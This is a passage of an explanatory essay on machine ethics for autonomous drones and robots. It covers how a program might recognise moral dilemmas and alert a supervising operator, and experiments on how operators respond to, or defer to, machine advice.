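An operator can weigh such arguments only after learning that there is a decision to make. Under authority sharing, one person may supervise several vehicles, and most of what the vehicles do requires no moral judgement. If the drone's program does not recognise that the missile has created a dilemma, it will continue its mission without alerting anyone. Too many alerts would also do harm, since people warned about every routine manoeuvre tend to stop reading the warnings.

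The 2018 article left out how to recognise a dilemma, though ONERA later credited the thesis with a formalism for doing so. A program needs a definition of a dilemma that it can compute, but the researchers involved used several definitions that do not always agree.

### What counts as a dilemma?

In 2018, Bonnemains and colleagues defined an ethical dilemma as a situation with no satisfying decision, where it is therefore impossible to decide without overriding a moral principle. They took this definition from a 1980 article by Aroskar. The second condition does not clearly follow from the first. A rescue robot that can reach only one of two trapped people may override no moral principle by saving the nearer one, but the outcome is still unsatisfying.

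In its 2019 call for a follow-up doctorate, ONERA described a robot as facing a moral dilemma when each possible decision would offend at least one moral value of a human who had to decide in the same context. The robot's designers therefore have to know this imagined human's values, which may differ between operators, though the robot needs no values of its own. In the drone case, an officer who cares about both the civilians and the troops who depend on the factory's ammunition would face a dilemma, but one who cares only about the civilians would not.

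"Offends" is also weaker than "overrides" (the French verb, *froisser*, is also used for hurt feelings). Taken literally, the definition could cover a delivery robot's choice between being late and being noisy, if its owner thinks it wrong to break a promise and wrong to wake the neighbours.

The ETHICAA project used a broader notion, the ethical conflict, meaning a situation with no "good" solution. According to a project description from the Institut Henri Fayol, part of the engineering school Mines Saint-Étienne, such a conflict can occur within a single agent, between an agent and the rules of its system, between an agent and a human operator, or among several agents. An agent and its operator may each see a clear answer and still disagree, so a program that examined only its own verdicts would miss some of these conflicts.

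### A simple test

None of these definitions gives a procedure for recognising a dilemma, but the model's verdicts could be used to build one. One possible test is that a dilemma exists when every available decision is unacceptable under at least one framework. This test is an illustration and comes from neither of the published papers. It is close to the part of the 2018 definition about overriding a principle, because a decision is unacceptable in the model when it violates a framework's principles.

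| Case | Frameworks under which each option is unacceptable | Dilemma? |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Push: deontological, double effect. Do nothing: utilitarian, double effect | Yes |
| Original trolley case | Move the switch: none. Do nothing: consequentialist, double effect | No |
| Drone, humans ranked above goods | Shield: double effect. Pursue: utilitarian, and double effect with OneForEach | Yes |
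| Drone, humans ranked above goods, self-sacrifice exempt | Shield: none. Pursue: as above | No |
| Drone, no ranking, EachForOne | Shield: double effect. Pursue: none | No |
| Drone, no ranking, OneForEach | Shield: double effect. Pursue: double effect | Yes |

The second row is awkward because Bonnemains and colleagues gave the original trolley case as their first example of an ethical dilemma. No framework rules out moving the switch, so a machine using this test would divert the trolley and kill someone without alerting anybody. The test detects broken principles, but not the regret that the 2018 article describes when explaining why rescue robots and autonomous cars need ethical reasoning.

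In the drone case, only the means test counts against shielding the civilians. If a designer exempts a machine's own loss from that test, as many people would want, shielding becomes acceptable under all three frameworks and the dilemma disappears. But the launcher still threatens the factory, and the commanders would presumably want to know this before they lose the only drone assigned to stop it.

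A gap in the rankings can also hide a dilemma. If the designer has not ranked humans above goods, utilitarian ethics leaves both decisions undetermined. Under EachForOne, no framework then counts against pursuing the mission, so the drone lets the missile through and sends no alert.

A stricter test could report a dilemma unless some decision is acceptable under every framework. It would flag the unranked drone case, but also any choice between two harmless options whose benefits nobody has ranked, such as which of two empty fields to survey first. The operator would then start ignoring warnings again.

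Any test of this kind depends on the facts and decisions included in the model. If the drone's sensors miss the civilians, its description of the situation contains no fact about humans, and with EachForOne no framework counts against the mission. If the drone could shoot down the missile and still destroy the launcher, there would be no dilemma, but a program given only two decisions would still report a dilemma.

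The frameworks can judge a situation only after it has been formally described, so the agent would have to describe and judge even its routine choices to find the few that pose a dilemma. A simpler first check, such as whether anyone is at risk, might narrow the search, but it would need its own rules, and those could miss some dilemmas.

### Arguments instead of an answer

If the drone recognised the dilemma and alerted its operator, Bonnemains and colleagues wanted it to offer arguments for and against each decision. Their doubt that moral considerations fit on a single scale is a good reason for this. Without such a scale, no calculation can settle every dilemma, and the operator most needs to know where the frameworks disagree.

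In the drone case, the operator could learn that shielding protects people, whom the designer ranked above equipment, but uses the loss of the drone as the means. Pursuing the mission does not use harm to anyone as a means, but it is proportionate only if saving the factory justifies the harm to the civilians. An operator who had thought only about the number of casualties might have missed both points about means.

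MedEthEx, a medical adviser by Anderson and colleagues that the 2018 article reviews, instead learns from earlier cases which of its three duties matters more when they conflict. The duties are to protect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and promote the patient's welfare. Learning this way requires cases with a "right" decision, but Bonnemains and colleagues chose their dilemmas because none has a truly right answer.

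They thought methods from the study of argumentation were relevant. Trevor Bench-Capon had built graphs of arguments that include the values at stake, and Yilmaz and colleagues had computed a balance between supporting and attacking arguments. The 2018 model only computes verdicts, which someone still has to turn into arguments.

Consulting the operator also affects who is responsible. According to ONERA, the algorithm's designer is responsible for the choice if the robot is fully autonomous, and the operator is responsible if the operator and robot share authority. An alert may therefore shift responsibility for a decision from the designer to the operator. This seems fair only if the operator has enough time to decide and understands what the machine has computed.

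### Operators choosing a crash site

Researchers at ONERA and ISAE had studied how operators behave in such a situation before Bonnemains's model existed. In *Human-Robot Systems Facing Ethical Conflicts* (2015), Collart, Gateau and two colleagues, including Tessier, asked whether people would let a machine decide if it seemed to make "ethical" decisions.

In the experiment, each of 22 participants supervised ten simulated aerial vehicles that were surveying a city. Participants were kept busy managing flight parameters and memorising instructions to apply later. They then had to choose where a damaged vehicle would crash. They could confirm the vehicle's default choice, change it or let it take effect. One crash involved a moral choice, and a control crash did not. Two groups faced the crashes in opposite orders. An eye tracker followed each participant's gaze, and a sensor measured blood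 oxygenation in the prefrontal cortex, which earlier research had linked to moral dilemmas.

Only one participant let the vehicle choose. The eye tracker showed that 19 of the 22 never saw the vehicle's default decision, so most of them cannot have been rejecting that decision. Collart and colleagues therefore left open whether distrust of the machine explained the participants' behaviour, and listed the poor design of the decision windows among the limits of the experiment.

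Participants took 14.1 seconds on average to respond in the moral case and 11.9 seconds in the other. The difference was not statistically significant, and individual times varied widely. Response times depended on the order of the two crashes, perhaps because the first one came as a surprise. Prefrontal oxygenation rose, but the researchers could not attribute this to moral reasoning, since surprise or hand movements might explain it. They planned a new version with 40 repetitions per condition, partly to remove the surprise.

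A small experiment with a faulty interface reveals little about how people reason morally, but it gives a rough idea of how much time an operator has to decide. An operator with other work to do decided in about 15 seconds. That is long enough to pick a site on a map, but hardly long enough to read what three moral theories imply about each site. There might be even less time if a missile were already in flight.

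How an alert describes the options may also influence the operator's choice. Collart and colleagues classified 18 of the 22 participants as utilitarian, based on choices that referred to the number and youth of the people in a residential area. Bonnemains and colleagues later criticised the Moral Machine, an MIT website about unavoidable car accidents, for sorting the possible victims into young or old, athletic or obese, law-abiding or not. They thought this led visitors to base their choices on obviously biased categories. A drone that reported the ages of the people below could have the same effect on its operator.

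### When operators follow the advice

Operators who do read the machine's recommendations may adopt them too readily. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with an adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers. The options that spared more soldiers led to the same number of total deaths or fewer.

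After making a first choice, every cadet received written advice to minimise total deaths, which favoured saving the soldiers. Thirty of the 62 changed their answer. The share was almost the same whether the adviser was a robot (20 of 41) or a human (10 of 21). The same adviser then recommended protecting the civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 changed their answer again. About half of the 30 ended with their first choice.

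Tossell and colleagues had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. All the cadets also received the two recommendations in the same order. But second thoughts alone can't easily explain a shift of this size, followed by another when the advice was reversed. Wolff reached a similar result in a dissertation of four studies, finding no meaningful difference in how persuasive AI and human advisers were. People were less likely to keep their original decision when the advice opposed it, and Wolff suggested that they adopt an AI's advice partly to save effort.

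These findings weaken the idea that the human remains the real decision-maker as long as the machine only advises. They do not support full autonomy, though, because an operator who is sometimes swayed can still catch some errors that an unsupervised machine would make. Tossell and colleagues recommended presenting competing values at the same time, which Bonnemains's several frameworks would allow. The experiment did not test this, because the cadets read the opposing recommendations one after the other.

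### Justifications that an operator can understand

ONERA thought the main thing still missing was a justification for each judgement that would be relevant enough to a human. According to the call, designers need this when deciding what an algorithm should compute, and operators need it when they and the machine disagree about what to do. The next student was to study how programs generate justifications and arguments, and devise a way to produce and present them.

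The drone case shows why printing out the derivation would not be enough. The verdict against shielding depends on the formula *drone destroyed ⊢ F humans safe*, which few operators could read. If the formula were put in plain words, an operator might well reply that nobody minds using a drone that way, or that the interception is what saves the civilians. Either reply would be useful because it challenges the premise behind the verdict. A justification that mentioned only "the doctrine of double effect" would sound more authoritative and give the operator less to object to.

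The model cannot justify some of its verdicts. A program can report that the modellers labelled both of the drone's options good, but it cannot explain why letting a missile hit civilians counts as good unless someone has recorded the reason for the label. Fixing this would require adding content to the formalism, not just presenting its results better. ONERA did ask the next student to define the concepts the formalism would need to produce justifications.

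### Learned behaviour and user preferences

Rémy Chaput began a doctorate on a related problem two months before Bonnemains defended his thesis, with Olivier Boissier of the ETHICAA team as a co-director. *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system* (Chaput, 2022) uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and learns from feedback. The feedback depends on how well an action complies with given moral values.

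One chapter, *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, concerns what happens when feedback about several values is combined into a single score. If an agent can get up to ten points for each of two values, a total of ten could mean five for each, or nine for one and one for the other. Chaput objected that with aggregated feedback people do not know that there is a trade-off. If they know, they can decide deliberately whether to satisfy all the values equally or put one first, and Chaput held that this choice should follow the users' preferences.

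This resembles Bonnemains and colleagues' argument against a single moral scale. However, their model keeps the frameworks' verdicts separate and has no rule for choosing between them, whereas Chaput's agents settle the dilemma using their users' preferences, which can vary with the context. Bonnemains and colleagues started from philosophical theories and wrote the rankings and labels by hand, so someone would have to revise them if social attitudes changed. In *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, the closing chapter of his thesis, Chaput called the capacity to adapt crucial because social mores constantly evolve, and also stressed keeping humans in control.

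An agent given preferences in advance could act on them in the last few seconds without consulting anyone. This would also avoid the problem of an operator who defers to whatever the machine recommends. But a preference formed in one situation may not suit the next. A drone that simply applied the preferences of an operator who puts the mission first would pursue the mission without ever showing the operator the argument for protecting the civilians.
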